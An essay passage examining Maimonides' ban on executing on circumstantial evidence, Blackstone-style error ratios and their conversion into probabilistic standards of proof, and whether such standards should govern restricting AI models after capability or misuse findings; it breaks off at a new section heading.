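# Maimonides' thousand-to-one rule and the proof needed to call an AI system dangerous

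## What Maimonides ruled and how it would apply to AI

Maimonides' thousand-to-one rule is the principle that it is better for a court to acquit a thousand guilty people than to put one innocent person to death. Moses Maimonides (1138–1204), a Jewish philosopher who wrote a major code of Jewish law, gave it in twelfth-century Egypt as a reason why judges may not execute anyone on circumstantial evidence, however strong. English-speaking lawyers know a milder version from the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer. Such principles also imply how sure a court must be before it acts, since a court that considers wrongful punishment far worse than wrongful acquittal will require a great deal of proof before it punishes anyone.

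AI developers and governments face similar decisions, usually with incomplete evidence. They test AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping somebody make a biological weapon, and they watch for people who use the systems to do harm. When they find signs of danger, they may hold a system back, add safeguards or ban a user. Somebody who admires Maimonides' rule might conclude that nobody should impose such limits until the danger is almost completely proven. Whether that follows depends on his reasons for the rule.

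### The bloody knife

The rule comes from Maimonides' *Sefer HaMitzvot* (*The Book of Commandments*), which lists and briefly explains the 613 commandments that Jews traditionally count in the Torah, the first five books of the Bible. He wrote it in Arabic at Fustat, in Egypt, between about 1167 and 1179, as an introduction to his law code, the *Mishneh Torah*. The list has 248 things to do and 365 prohibitions, and prohibition 290 forbids a court to punish on conjecture. The first of the book's opening principles excludes from the list anything that rabbis enacted after the Bible, so Maimonides took the ban on conjecture to be a law of the Torah itself.

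Maimonides explains his ruling with a case, available in full in Hebrew and English on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish writings. A man chases his enemy to kill him. The enemy escapes into a house and the pursuer runs in after him. Other people follow and find the enemy dying, with the pursuer standing over him, holding a knife that drips blood. The Sanhedrin, the high court, may not execute the pursuer, because no witness saw the killing.

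Maimonides built his medieval argument on an older case. He found the prohibition in Exodus 23:7, "do not kill an innocent righteous man", and took the scene from the Mekhilta, an early rabbinic commentary on Exodus. The facts in the Mekhilta are worse for the accused than in Maimonides' version. Before the killing, the witnesses warn the pursuer that the man he is chasing is a son of the covenant and that killing him is punishable by death. Jewish law required such a warning before anyone could be executed, as OU Torah's *82. Circumstantial Evidence* explains. The witnesses then look away, missing only the blow itself, and when they look back the man is dying and the sword is dripping. The rabbis of the Mekhilta cite the verse from Exodus to rule that the pursuer is not liable to death.

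In a parallel passage in the Babylonian Talmud, also on Sefaria, judges describe much the same scene to witnesses in capital trials as an example of insufficient evidence, telling them that if this is all they saw, it is as if they saw nothing. The passage continues with a story about the sage Shimon ben Shatach, who swore that he had once followed a man into a ruin and found him holding a bloody sword beside a victim in convulsions. Shimon said, "Wicked person, who has killed this man? Either you or I." He knew that he was not the killer, so he was about as certain of the man's guilt as inference could make him. He still held that he could do nothing, because the Torah requires two or three witnesses and he had not seen the killing. He left the man to God, and a snake bit the man before they had moved from the spot.

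The ancient rabbis understood probability but declined to let it decide capital cases. *Probability in the Talmud* (Rabinovitch, 1969), published in the statistics journal *Biometrika*, collects passages in which they added, multiplied and compared probabilities and set criteria for sampling.

The less-discussed second half of Commandment 290 bars a court from combining testimony about different offences. Suppose one witness saw a man work on the Sabbath, another saw him worship an idol, and each had warned him. Both are capital offences, but the court may not convict him of either, because each has only one witness. If, to use invented numbers, each witness is right nine times in ten and their errors are independent, the chance that the man is innocent of both charges is one in a hundred. He still goes free, because the court needs proof of a particular act, not just a strong impression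 that he must be guilty of something. It can be tempting to form the same kind of impression of an AI system from middling results on tests of different abilities, but Maimonides' rule would not accept that as proof.

Maimonides' examples of the ban on conjecture are all about death, but the Talmud passage also discusses money. It cites Rabbi Aha, who held that if a rutting camel is rampaging among other camels and one is found dead beside it, the rampaging camel's owner must pay. This is fairly strong conjecture, based on known dangerous behaviour and proximity. The rabbis then dispute whether conjecture suffices in money cases, and the passage leaves room for both views. The strict rules were also not the only means of dealing with killers. The court and the king had wider powers, which Enker (2018), in *Foundations of Jewish Criminal Law*, a study in Hebrew, treats as the remedy for a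 formal system that could hardly convict anyone. Limiting a piece of software is much more like making the camel's owner pay than like executing someone, which is already some reason to hesitate before applying the capital rule to AI.

### Two arguments

Maimonides expects his readers to find the ruling strange and asks them not to dismiss it. He then gives two reasons for it close together. These should be assessed separately, because one could be sound even if the other is not.

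The famous one is the comparison of errors:

1. A court that refuses to execute on strong appearances will, at worst, acquit some guilty people.
2. A court that does execute on strong appearances will sometimes kill somebody innocent.
3. Killing one innocent person is worse than acquitting a thousand guilty ones.
4. So a court should not execute on strong appearances.

This argument has a gap, because its conclusion follows only if the refusals let off fewer than about a thousand guilty people for every innocent person they save. If the inference from the bloody knife went wrong once in a million cases, a court that refused to rely on it would acquit 999,999 murderers to save one innocent man, which is too many by premise 3. Maimonides offers no estimate of how often such inferences go wrong, and he could hardly have had one. The words "at worst" in premise 1 also leave out whatever the freed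 man might go on to do to other people.

The number 1,000 is less well attested in the text than the rest of the argument. It appears in Berel Bell's English translation of Maimonides, on Chabad.org, and in an older one by Charles Chavel. *n Guilty Men* (Volokh, 1997), a legal scholar's half-comic history of such ratios, quotes a version in which letting a thousand guilty people go is "better and more satisfactory" than a single wrongful execution, and reads it as a ratio of 1,000 for capital cases. The Hebrew and English text on Sefaria has no such sentence. It makes the comparison more plainly, saying that a court that declines to rely on appearances will at most acquit a sinner, while one that relies on them will sometimes kill an innocent person.

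No source consulted here explains the difference. Friedberg (2013) comes closest, pointing out in *Crafting the 613 Commandments* that the Hebrew translations of Maimonides' book go back to different versions of it, and that it is impossible at this stage to be sure which represents his final view. Chavel worked from a modern Hebrew translation by Joseph Kafih, who used an Arabic text. Different versions could explain why the sentence appears in some texts and not others, but Friedberg's remark concerns the book as a whole and does not settle the history of this sentence. Without the sentence, premise 3 claims only that killing an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, by some margin that Maimonides leaves open.

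The exact number may not matter much. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, complained that writers on how many guilty men should go free to spare one innocent behaved like bidders at an auction, raising the number from ten to a hundred to a thousand to outdo each other in humanity. Volokh quotes him at length, and also notes that the verse in Exodus, which forbids killing the innocent and mentions no trade-off, could imply an infinite ratio. On that reading, Maimonides' ratio protects the innocent less than the verse does.

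The other argument is the warning about falling standards, and here the texts agree:

1. Possibilities form a wide and continuous range, from the almost certain to the very unlikely.
2. If the law let judges execute when guilt was almost certain, they would go on to execute when it was a little less certain, and then when it was less certain again.
3. In the end they would kill people on slight conjecture, as each judge's imagination suggested.
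4. Only a rule that shuts out conjecture altogether, and insists on witnesses who know that the act took place, will stop this.
5. So the law must shut out conjecture even where it is very probably correct.

Maimonides accepts that the man with the knife may well be guilty and that executing him might, taken alone, be just. He worries about the cases that come after. He is predicting how judges will behave once they are allowed to weigh likelihoods, which can turn out true or false. The prediction doesn't depend on the ratio in his "thousand" sentence.

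The two arguments also recommend different kinds of rule. If the problem with conjecture is the balance of errors, the remedy is to require a higher probability of guilt, and people can debate how high. If the problem is that judges gradually lower their standards, a required probability is vulnerable too, because a judge who is supposed to be 99.9 percent sure may settle for 99.8 when the defendant seems brutal. Maimonides instead required a particular kind of evidence, the testimony of two people who saw the crime. Witnesses lie and make mistakes, so this cannot have guaranteed that no innocent person died, but it gave judges a test that they would find hard to relax. Modern readers naturally turn his ruling into a required probability, and applying it to AI more or less demands this, but doing so follows the argument about errors and abandons the one about falling standards.

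### How an AI system comes to count as dangerous

The AI systems at issue are general-purpose models, like those behind chatbots, that can write, program and carry out tasks on a computer. Their makers train them on enormous amounts of data and do not specify line by line what they can do, so people have to test a model to learn whether it can help with something dangerous.

The process usually starts with tests, which developers call evaluations. Testers ask the model hard questions about, for example, laboratory methods for growing viruses. They check whether it can break into a practice computer network. Specialists spend days trying to get it to give help it is supposed to refuse. Sometimes researchers run an uplift trial, an experiment that compares how well people do a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with and without the model's help.

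Someone, perhaps at the developer or in a government, must then compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or a law requires added safeguards. A hypothetical threshold is that the model can substantially help a person with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. A conclusion that the model has reached the threshold is a capability finding. The finding triggers a restriction, which here can mean anything from filters on certain topics or closer monitoring to withholding the model from the public.

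Concluding from a test that a model is dangerous always requires inference, because evaluators see the model answer questions or complete a staged task, not help a terrorist. How good that inference can be is disputed. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that recent American and European regulation wrongly assumes that benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, can validate the safety of AI much as crash tests do for cars or clinical trials for drugs. Whoever is right, a capability finding closely resembles the case of the man with the knife. Read literally, Commandment 290 requires eyewitnesses to the deed, so it would permit almost no capability findings.

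A misuse finding is a conclusion that a person or organisation has used a model for a harmful or forbidden purpose. It commonly begins with software that scans conversations for signs of trouble. Detectors of this type seldom give a flat yes or no. Route Fifty's *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* (2026), which is about AI in police and security work, describes how they produce probabilities and how engineers choose the level of confidence that triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more real threats but also raises more false alarms. In more careful arrangements, a person reads the flagged conversation before anyone closes the account or calls the police. The evidence for a misuse finding can be closer to what Maimonides wanted, because there may be a record of the exact words the user typed, though it will not always show who was typing or why.

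Two kinds of mistake are possible, both in court and in judging AI systems. A false alarm means treating an innocent person as guilty or a safe system as dangerous. A miss means treating a guilty person as innocent or a dangerous system as safe.

| | Capital trial | Capability finding | Misuse finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarm** | The court executes an innocent person | The developer restricts a model that lacks the dangerous ability | The company bans a user who did nothing forbidden |
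| **Miss** | The court acquits a murderer | The model goes out without added safeguards, though it has the ability | The harmful user keeps the account |

### The proposal

The standard of proof is how probable a claim must be before a decision-maker acts on it. It differs from a capability threshold, which is the level of ability a model must reach, though the two are easy to confuse. In a driving test, the threshold is the skill a candidate must have, and the standard of proof is how sure the examiner must be that the candidate has it. A developer could set a very low capability threshold and demand overwhelming evidence that a model had crossed it, or set a high one and act on weak evidence.

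In decision theory, the right standard of proof depends on how good or bad each possible outcome is. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) sets this out for algorithms that help to decide whom to detain or exclude. There are four outcomes, two correct and two mistaken. Once somebody has put a value on each, those values determine the probability above which acting is the better choice. On this view, setting a standard of proof amounts to judging how the outcomes compare. If a false alarm is a thousand times worse than a miss, the standard is about 99.9 percent. From here on, "near-certainty" means that figure.

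The burden of proof is a separate matter, which determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In a criminal trial, the prosecution does. People disagree about who should lose in the case of AI, but they often use the same language, which hides the disagreement. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and asked for safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter uses the criminal courts' phrase but reverses the burden, so that the developer has to prove the system is safe. The precautionary principle also tends to put the burden on the developer. *Regulating AI My Long Read QA with Bronwyn Howell*, an interview from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the principle as allowing a technology only if it is guaranteed to do no harm, or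 else under tight conditions, after testing, with any harm below a set level.

Who bears the burden of proof can matter more than how high the standard is. Suppose tests on a new model leave a 10 percent probability that it has reached a threshold for helping with biological weapons. If the people who want a restriction must prove to near-certainty that the model has reached the threshold, they fall far short and the model is released. If the developer must prove to near-certainty that it has *not*, the developer also fails, since 90 percent is well short of 99.9, and the restriction applies. The evidence and the required level of certainty are the same in both cases. An appeal to Maimonides for high standards of proof is therefore of little use for AI until somebody specifies who must meet them.

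Maimonides' ruling puts the burden of proof on the court, because the court wants to act against the accused. In the AI case, the party seeking a restriction takes the place of the Sanhedrin, and the model or its user takes the place of the accused pursuer. It is debatable whether a model belongs in that position. Volokh remarks in passing that objects, including computers, do not typically enjoy a presumption of innocence. But people's interests are also at stake, since a developer that has to shelve a safe model loses money and its customers lose a useful tool.

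Scholars have applied such ratios to computing before, but to decisions made by machines. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), which is about algorithms that make decisions on other people's behalf, uses the ten-to-one maxim as its example of a lopsided error rate with a good social justification. It adds that decision-makers may also favour lopsided errors for selfish reasons, such as avoiding complaints. Applying Maimonides' rule to findings about AI systems themselves is new here, and the warning about selfish reasons also applies. A company that bears most of the harm from false alarms about its products, but only part of the harm from missed dangers, would favour a very high standard of proof even without Maimonides' rule.

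Under the proposal, no company or government may restrict an AI system or its users until it is about 99.9 percent probable that the system has reached a capability threshold or that the user has done something forbidden. Testing and investigation may continue, since the rule governs only what follows from a finding. In its plain form, the rule treats light and heavy restrictions alike, although Maimonides was discussing the death penalty. If a model's own testers thought it 95 percent likely to have crossed the threshold for biological weapons, it would still be released to the public without even an extra filter.

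## What a thousand to one means as a standard of proof

Modern readers get the figure of 99.9 percent, which Maimonides never mentions, by treating his "thousand" as a comparison of harms and doing a little algebra. His sentence could also mean two other things, neither of which yields a standard of proof.

### Costs, counts or a flat ban

Read as a comparison of harms, the sentence means that killing one innocent person is as bad as acquitting a thousand guilty ones. The thousand is then how many times worse a false alarm is than a miss. Somebody could hold this view without knowing how often courts make either mistake.

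The sentence could instead describe the results of a good court system, in which about a thousand guilty people go free for every innocent person the courts execute. The thousand is then an error ratio, the number of actual misses for each false alarm, which someone could count if they knew which defendants were guilty.

Or Maimonides may have meant to forbid execution on conjecture outright, and used "a thousand" for emphasis, as people do when they complain of having said something a thousand times. The wording does not settle the matter. "Better" suggests comparing how bad each error is. But the translation that Volokh quotes speaks of killing an innocent man "once in a way", an old idiom for "now and then", which slightly favours reading the number as a count of errors.

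Strictly speaking, the sentence sets only a minimum. Someone who would free a million murderers to spare one innocent man would also agree that freeing a thousand is better than killing him. The sentence is therefore consistent with thinking that executing an innocent man is any number of times worse than freeing a murderer, from a thousand up to the infinite ratio that Volokh finds in the verse from Exodus. Reading such sentences as exact ratios leads to strange results. Volokh scores the Roman emperor Trajan at one to one, because Trajan thought it better to leave a guilty man's crime unpunished than to condemn an innocent man. But Trajan was explaining why courts should not condemn people on suspicion. If he had thought the two mistakes equally bad, he should have condemned everyone who was more likely guilty than not, including many people on suspicion alone.

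If a wrongful execution were infinitely worse than a wrongful acquittal, a court could accept no risk of killing an innocent person, so it could never execute anyone. That is hard to reconcile with what Maimonides allowed. He insisted on witnesses who had no doubt that the act took place, but the judges had to rely on their testimony, which could be wrong. Jewish law let the court execute on that testimony, so it accepted some risk.

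Maimonides also rejected evidence that could carry less risk of error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes a puzzle from the legal scholar Charles Nesson, in which 100 prisoners are exercising in a yard and 99 of them kill the only guard. With no other evidence, a prisoner picked at random is 99 percent likely to be guilty, yet many people feel that this isn't enough to convict him. If 1,999 of 2,000 prisoners took part instead, each would be 99.95 percent likely to be guilty. A court that read the rule strictly as a trade-off between freeing the guilty and executing the innocent would execute all 2,000, because sparing them would free 1,999 murderers to save one innocent man, and the rule tolerates only a thousand. Maimonides would presumably have spared them all, because no witness could testify that any particular prisoner struck the guard.

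So the flat ban describes his law best, and "a thousand" is there for emphasis. Some scholars read Blackstone's ten in a similar way. The law professor Michael Risinger, quoted in William Cullerne Bown's annotated bibliography *Blackstone's Ratio in contemporary jurisprudence* (Quantitative Jurisprudence), thinks Blackstone meant only that convicting an innocent person is morally much worse than acquitting a guilty one, and happened to choose ten to make the point. Epps (2015), in *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice*, likewise treats the maxim as shorthand for the idea that avoiding wrongful convictions matters more than overall accuracy.

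English courts may once have come close to requiring proof beyond any doubt. In the usual account, which some historians dispute, early jurors believed that convicting an innocent man would damn their souls, so they acquitted on any doubt, however far-fetched, and rarely convicted (Pi, Parisi and Luppi, *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, 2019). A rule like that doesn't help decide when to restrict an AI system, because no evaluation is beyond any doubt. Anyone who wants to borrow a standard of proof from Maimonides has to use the cost reading, even though it is not the most faithful one.

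### From a ratio to a probability

The legal scholar John Kaplan published the best-known derivation in 1968. It runs as follows, for a court or for anyone deciding whether to restrict an AI system:

1. Let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that the person is guilty or the system dangerous.
2. Let a miss cost 1 unit and a false alarm cost *k* units, so that *k* is the cost ratio.
3. Acting is a mistake only if the person is innocent or the system safe, which has probability 1 − *p*. The expected cost of acting is therefore *k*(1 − *p*).
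4. Holding back is a mistake only if the person is guilty or the system dangerous, so its expected cost is *p*.
5. Acting is the cheaper choice when *p* is greater than *k*(1 − *p*), which rearranges to *p* > *k*/(*k* + 1).

Suppose wrongly restricting a model is *k* times as bad as wrongly leaving it alone, and testers think a particular model is 95 percent likely to have reached a capability threshold. If *k* is 1,000, restricting the model has an expected loss of 50 units (1,000 times 0.05) and leaving it alone has an expected loss of 0.95, so the developer should leave it alone. If *k* is 10, the expected loss from restricting it is only 0.5, so the developer should restrict it. The same evidence can therefore support either decision, depending on *k*, and the right *k* for AI may be far from a thousand.

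Volokh lists other numbers proposed for the criminal courts. The English chief justice John Fortescue suggested twenty in 1471, the seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale suggested five, and Benjamin Franklin suggested a hundred. If we treat each number as how many times worse it is to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one, we get the following standards of proof.

| Cost ratio (*k*) | Who or what it represents | Standard of proof |
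|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Maimonides | 99.9% |
| 100 | Franklin | 99.0% |
| 20 | Fortescue | 95.2% |
| 10 | Blackstone | 90.9% |
| 5 | Hale | 83.3% |
| 1 | The two mistakes are equally bad | 50% |
| 1/100 | A miss is a hundred times worse than a false alarm | about 1% |

Going from Blackstone's ten to Maimonides' thousand reduces the doubt that a court may tolerate from one chance in 11 to one in 1,001. The court therefore needs far more evidence, even though the standard rises by only nine percentage points.

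Bentham complained that the numbers went up as at an auction, and he objected mostly to where the bidding ended. The last bidders, he wrote, would let nobody be condemned without "mathematical or absolute certainty", and he said it followed that "nobody ought to be punished, lest an innocent man be punished". The formula supports him, because as *k* grows without limit, the standard approaches 100 percent, which real evidence never quite reaches. The bidders do not seem to have calculated their numbers. Thomas Starkie, writing on evidence in 1824, put the figure at ninety-nine and explained that he meant an indefinite number.

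American courts still quote these ratios but don't seem to use them. *Quantitative Jurisprudence* reports that state high courts have endorsed figures from 1 (Florida) to 100 (Oklahoma). By the formula, Florida should convict anyone even slightly more likely to be guilty than innocent, but it requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, like the rest of the United States. Pi and colleagues also found that courts have consistently refused to let defence lawyers include the ratio in jury instructions. Scholars still write about it, most recently in *The Blackstone ratio, modified* (2025), in the *Journal of Theoretical Politics*.

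People also act on cost ratios far below one, usually without saying so. Bushway, in *Estimating Empirical Blackstone Ratios*, calculated that an employer who turns away everyone with a prison record for fear of hiring a future killer must think that wrongly rejecting 930 harmless people is no worse than hiring one murderer. This is a cost ratio of 1/930, nearly the inverse of Maimonides' ratio, and a standard of proof of about 0.1 percent. The French mathematician Siméon-Denis Poisson had already noticed that the standard depends on the stakes. In *Recherches sur la probabilité des jugements* (1837), he wrote that a juror should convict only when the probability of guilt much exceeded that of innocence, but that the threshold was doubtless much lower in an army facing the enemy, or in trials for espionage.

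Near-certainty in this sense refers to the probability that a claim is true given all the evidence, which is easy to confuse with the accuracy of a test. Suppose one person in a thousand is guilty, and a screening test catches every guilty person and wrongly flags only one innocent person in a thousand. Screening a million people then flags 1,000 guilty people and 999 innocent ones, so a flagged person is only about 50 percent likely to be guilty. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives the general rule that the odds of guilt after a flag equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a guilty person is to be flagged than an innocent one. Raising the probability of guilt from one in a thousand to near-certainty takes a likelihood ratio of about a million. DNA evidence can be that strong, because the chance of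 a coincidental match can be as low as one in a trillion, but most evidence is far weaker.

A statistician's significance level measures how surprising the data would be if there were no effect, so it is not a standard of proof. If an evaluation reports that a model's advantage is significant at the 0.1 percent level, this does not mean that the advantage has a 99.9 percent probability of existing, let alone of being large enough to be dangerous. *Error Costs, Legal Standards of Proof and Statistical Significance* finds that fixed significance levels generally do not match either existing or optimal legal standards.

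Hamer (2004), in *Probabilistic Standards of Proof, Their Complements and the Errors*, points out that a high standard of proof for one side means a low one for the other. If the people who want a restriction must show with 99.9 percent probability that a system is dangerous, the developer wins if a doubt of a little over one in a thousand remains.

### What belongs in the cost ratio

The derivation above counts only mistakes, but correct verdicts also do good. Convicting a murderer may protect the next victim, and acquitting an innocent person spares them an ordeal. *On Rational Jurisprudence* (2022) interprets one decision rule for courts in terms of the average net social cost of a wrongful conviction and the average net social benefit of a correct one. Including that benefit can change the standard of proof.

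The tidy way to include the value of correct verdicts is to define *k* as a ratio of two differences. The numerator is how much worse it is to convict an innocent person than to acquit them, and the denominator is how much worse it is to acquit a guilty person than to convict them. Suppose a wrongful conviction is worth −1,000, a wrongful acquittal −1, and either correct verdict 0. Then *k* is 1,000. If a correct conviction is instead worth +1, the denominator doubles to 2, *k* falls to 500, and the standard falls to 99.8 percent. If a correct conviction is worth +99, *k* is only 10 and the standard is Blackstone's 90.9 percent, even though a wrongful conviction is still scored as a thousand times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

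DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, explains why only the differences between values count. Values are like temperatures in Celsius, which have an arbitrary zero. Calling 20 degrees twice as hot as 10 makes no sense, and neither does calling one outcome a thousand times as bad as another without specifying what each is compared with. Kelvin has a true zero, but DeKay calls the chance of finding one for human values "incredibly slim". So the claim that a false alarm is a thousand times worse than a miss is incomplete unless we specify what would have happened otherwise.

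The formula assumes that acting is right when the accusation is true and wrong when it is false. If either assumption fails, no standard of proof makes sense. If a punishment is too severe even for the guilty, as hanging would be for picking pockets, the court should acquit however strong the evidence is. If convicting innocent people somehow did more good than acquitting them, a court that cared only about results would convict everybody.

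The legal scholar Laurence Tribe worried that the costs might depend on the evidence. Convicting an innocent man on thin evidence may be worse than convicting one whom all the evidence pointed to, because the public finds it more outrageous. Tribe thought there could then be more than one probability at which the court should switch from acquitting to convicting, leaving it with no single standard. DeKay checked the algebra for costs that change linearly with the probability of guilt. Acquitting is clearly better when guilt has zero probability and convicting is clearly better when guilt is certain, so the resulting quadratic equation has only one solution in between. The court still has a single standard, though it may be a different probability than if the costs were fixed.

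The more serious gap is the standard's effect outside the individual case. Epps criticises the usual defence of Blackstone's ratio for looking "myopically" at the harm from errors in individual cases. A standard of proof also changes what people do. *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* (Kaplow, 2011) models a choice in which a lower standard deters more harm but also discourages useful activities that might be mistaken for harmful ones. The best rule in that model differs greatly from any rule based only on the probability of guilt. An AI developer who expects regulators to act on weak evidence might likewise drop a useful biology tool along with a dangerous one, and regulators would not discover that loss by examining a single finding more carefully.

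Laudan (2012), in *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice*, would replace Blackstone's ratio as the way to set the standard of proof. He would compare an innocent person's risk of being falsely convicted of a serious crime with their risk of becoming a victim of crime. That comparison would count the later victims of freed murderers, whom Maimonides leaves out. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen, whom Volokh quotes, made the same objection more bluntly: "Everything depends on what the guilty men have been doing".

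The formula can still be useful. It can account for the benefits of correct decisions and, in principle, the wider effects, if somebody can estimate them. But its output is only as good as the value chosen for *k*, and nearly everything people disagree about is included in *k*.

### Why counting mistakes gives the wrong standard

Even judges blur the difference between how bad each kind of error is and how often it happens. In *United States v. Fatico*, a 1978 case that Pi and colleagues quote, Judge Jack Weinstein wrote that a standard of 95 or 99 percent means that we would rather have twenty or a hundred guilty people go free than convict more than one innocent person. This is fine as a rough comparison of how bad the two errors are, but it is easily misread as a forecast. On that reading, a court that applies a 91 percent standard can expect to acquit ten guilty people for each innocent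 person it convicts.

DeKay shows that a standard of proof does not by itself determine the ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions. The ratio also depends on how well the court can tell the guilty from the innocent and on how many of the defendants are guilty. A 91 percent standard can produce any ratio, including one in which wrongful convictions outnumber wrongful acquittals.

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 defendants, half are guilty. The evidence against each adds up to a score, and higher scores are more incriminating. The scores of the guilty and the innocent follow bell curves with the same spread, but the guilty average is two standard deviations higher. The curves overlap, so about one innocent defendant in six scores above the midpoint between the two averages. The judges know all this and correctly convert every score into a probability of guilt.

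A score typical of guilty defendants implies an 88 percent probability of guilt. To reach 99.9 percent, a score has to be almost two and a half standard deviations above the guilty average, and only about 35 of the 5,000 guilty defendants score that high. The court would convict an innocent defendant about once in every 47 rounds of 10,000 trials. It would acquit about 4,965 guilty defendants in each round, or roughly 235,000 for each wrongful conviction.

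The court would have to lower its standard to about 98.6 percent to bring the actual error ratio down to about a thousand. It would then convict about 650 of the guilty and four or five innocent people. The table also shows what happens when the evidence is sharper or nearly all the defendants are guilty.

| Guilty and innocent defendants | Gap between the averages (standard deviations) | Standard of proof | Guilty acquitted | Innocent convicted | Error ratio |
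|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 and 5,000 | 2 | 99.9% | 4,965 | 0.02 | about 235,000 |
| 5,000 and 5,000 | 2 | 98.6% | 4,351 | 4.4 | about 1,000 |
| 5,000 and 5,000 | 2 | 90.9% | 2,801 | 79 | about 36 |
| 5,000 and 5,000 | 4 | 99.9% | 1,962 | 0.5 | about 4,000 |
| 9,990 and 10 | 2 | 90.9% | 5 | 9 | about 0.5 |

With the standard held at 99.9 percent, sharper evidence cuts the error ratio from about 235,000 to about 4,000. When all but ten of the defendants are guilty, Blackstone's 90.9 percent gives the innocent very little protection. The judges start out almost sure that any defendant is guilty, so they acquit only when a score points unusually strongly to innocence. Nine of the ten innocent defendants don't have such a score and are convicted.

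If the probabilities are sound, a 99.9 percent standard means that, on average, no more than one conviction in a thousand will be wrong. It sets no such limit on wrongful acquittals, and it doesn't minimize the total number of mistakes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a 50 percent standard always does that. In the court with the weaker evidence, where half the defendants are guilty, a 50 percent standard would produce about 1,590 mistakes, compared with nearly 5,000 at 99.9 percent, but half of the 1,590 would be wrongful convictions.

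The 99.9 percent standard is the one to trust because it leads to less total harm. Suppose a wrongful acquittal does one unit of harm and a wrongful conviction does a thousand. In the court with the weaker evidence, where half the defendants are guilty, mistakes do 4,986 units of harm at a standard of 99.9 percent. At 98.6 percent, where there are a thousand wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction, they do about 8,760. Acquitting everybody without a trial would do 5,000. So a court that aimed for the thousand-to-one error ratio would do far worse, by its own values, than a court that never convicted anyone. DeKay concludes that probabilistic standards are sound and that the mistake is aiming for a particular error ratio.

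The 99.9 percent standard does not do very well either, since it improves on acquitting everybody by only 14 units in 5,000. When the evidence is this weak and a wrongful conviction counts as so much worse than a wrongful acquittal, there is little point in holding trials.

The popular view is right that raising the standard of proof raises the ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions, but the standard alone doesn't determine that ratio. Justice John Harlan argued in a 1970 Supreme Court case, *In re Winship*, that a lower standard would free fewer guilty people and convict more innocent ones. Tribe and others took him to mean that the reasonable-doubt standard aims to make wrongful acquittals much more common than wrongful convictions. DeKay thinks they misread him, and that Harlan claimed only that lowering the standard lowers the ratio.

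An error ratio is also a bad target because a court can reach it by doing its job worse. A court that acquits ten guilty people for each innocent person it convicts could reach a thousand by acquitting 990 more guilty people, without convicting any fewer innocent ones. Likewise, a regulator who wanted a thousand missed AI dangers for each needless restriction would have to miss a thousand dangers first, and the leading developers release far fewer than a thousand models.

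## What each mistake costs in court and in AI

Maimonides does not defend his thousand-to-one ratio. Sefaria's *Capital Punishment*, a collection of Jewish texts, prints the "thousand" sentence in square brackets at the end of his ruling, and there he only asserts that freeing the guilty is preferable. Other writers have offered reasons, but anyone who wants to use his ratio for AI has to check whether those reasons still apply when the suspect is an AI system.

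### Why convicting the innocent seems worse

One reason is that a state that executes an innocent man kills him itself, whereas a state that acquits a murderer who kills again only fails to prevent the killing. Many people think doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, and they hold the state to this more strictly than anyone else. The law professor Laura Appleman accused Epps of glossing over the fact that the two parties in a criminal case are the accused and the state. In *One Last Word on the Blackstone Principle* (2016), Epps replied that he had spent many pages on the state's special role and still found the argument unconvincing.

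An AI developer's position is nearly the reverse of a court's. If a company releases a model that helps someone attack with a biological weapon, it has contributed to the attack by making the model and giving the attacker access to it. If it holds back a safe model, it only fails to provide something useful. A government's position is more like the court's. When it orders a company to withdraw a model, it acts against people who may have done nothing wrong, although it takes away their product rather than their lives. When it leaves a dangerous model alone, somebody else does the damage.

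Another reason is that innocent people have a right not to be punished, however many others their punishment might protect. William Paley, an eighteenth-century clergyman and philosopher whom Volokh quotes, thought that a man executed by mistake could be considered as "falling for his country". This is hard to accept, because the man didn't choose to die for his country and it has condemned him as a murderer. Restricting a model doesn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing. If the model was safe, its users and developer have a legitimate complaint, but they have no right to it regardless of the danger to others. The people whom an attack would kill have rights too. The argument has more force when a company bans a user for misuse, because the ban accuses that person of wrongdoing.

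Death also cannot be undone, as judges tell witnesses in capital trials in the Mishnah, the rabbinic law code from about 200 CE (Sanhedrin 4:5). A witness whose lie costs somebody money can pay it back and atone, but one whose lie gets a man executed is answerable for the man's blood and that of all the descendants he will never have. The judges then warn the witnesses against the opposite mistake, saying it is a sin to stay silent about what they saw.

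Most restrictions on AI are more like the money case, because a company can switch a model back on and refund its customers. But some losses from delay are permanent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, holding back a safe model for long enough would kill people as surely as a wrongful execution does, though nobody could identify the victims.

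A wrongful conviction usually includes a wrongful acquittal. *Beyond Protecting the Innocent*, from the Wilson Center for Science and Justice, points out that if the crime really happened and the court convicts the wrong man, the culprit goes free. The public then suffers the harm of both mistakes. Restricting a safe model does not normally release a dangerous one, which is another reason to expect a lower ratio of harms for AI.

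### What the guilty do next

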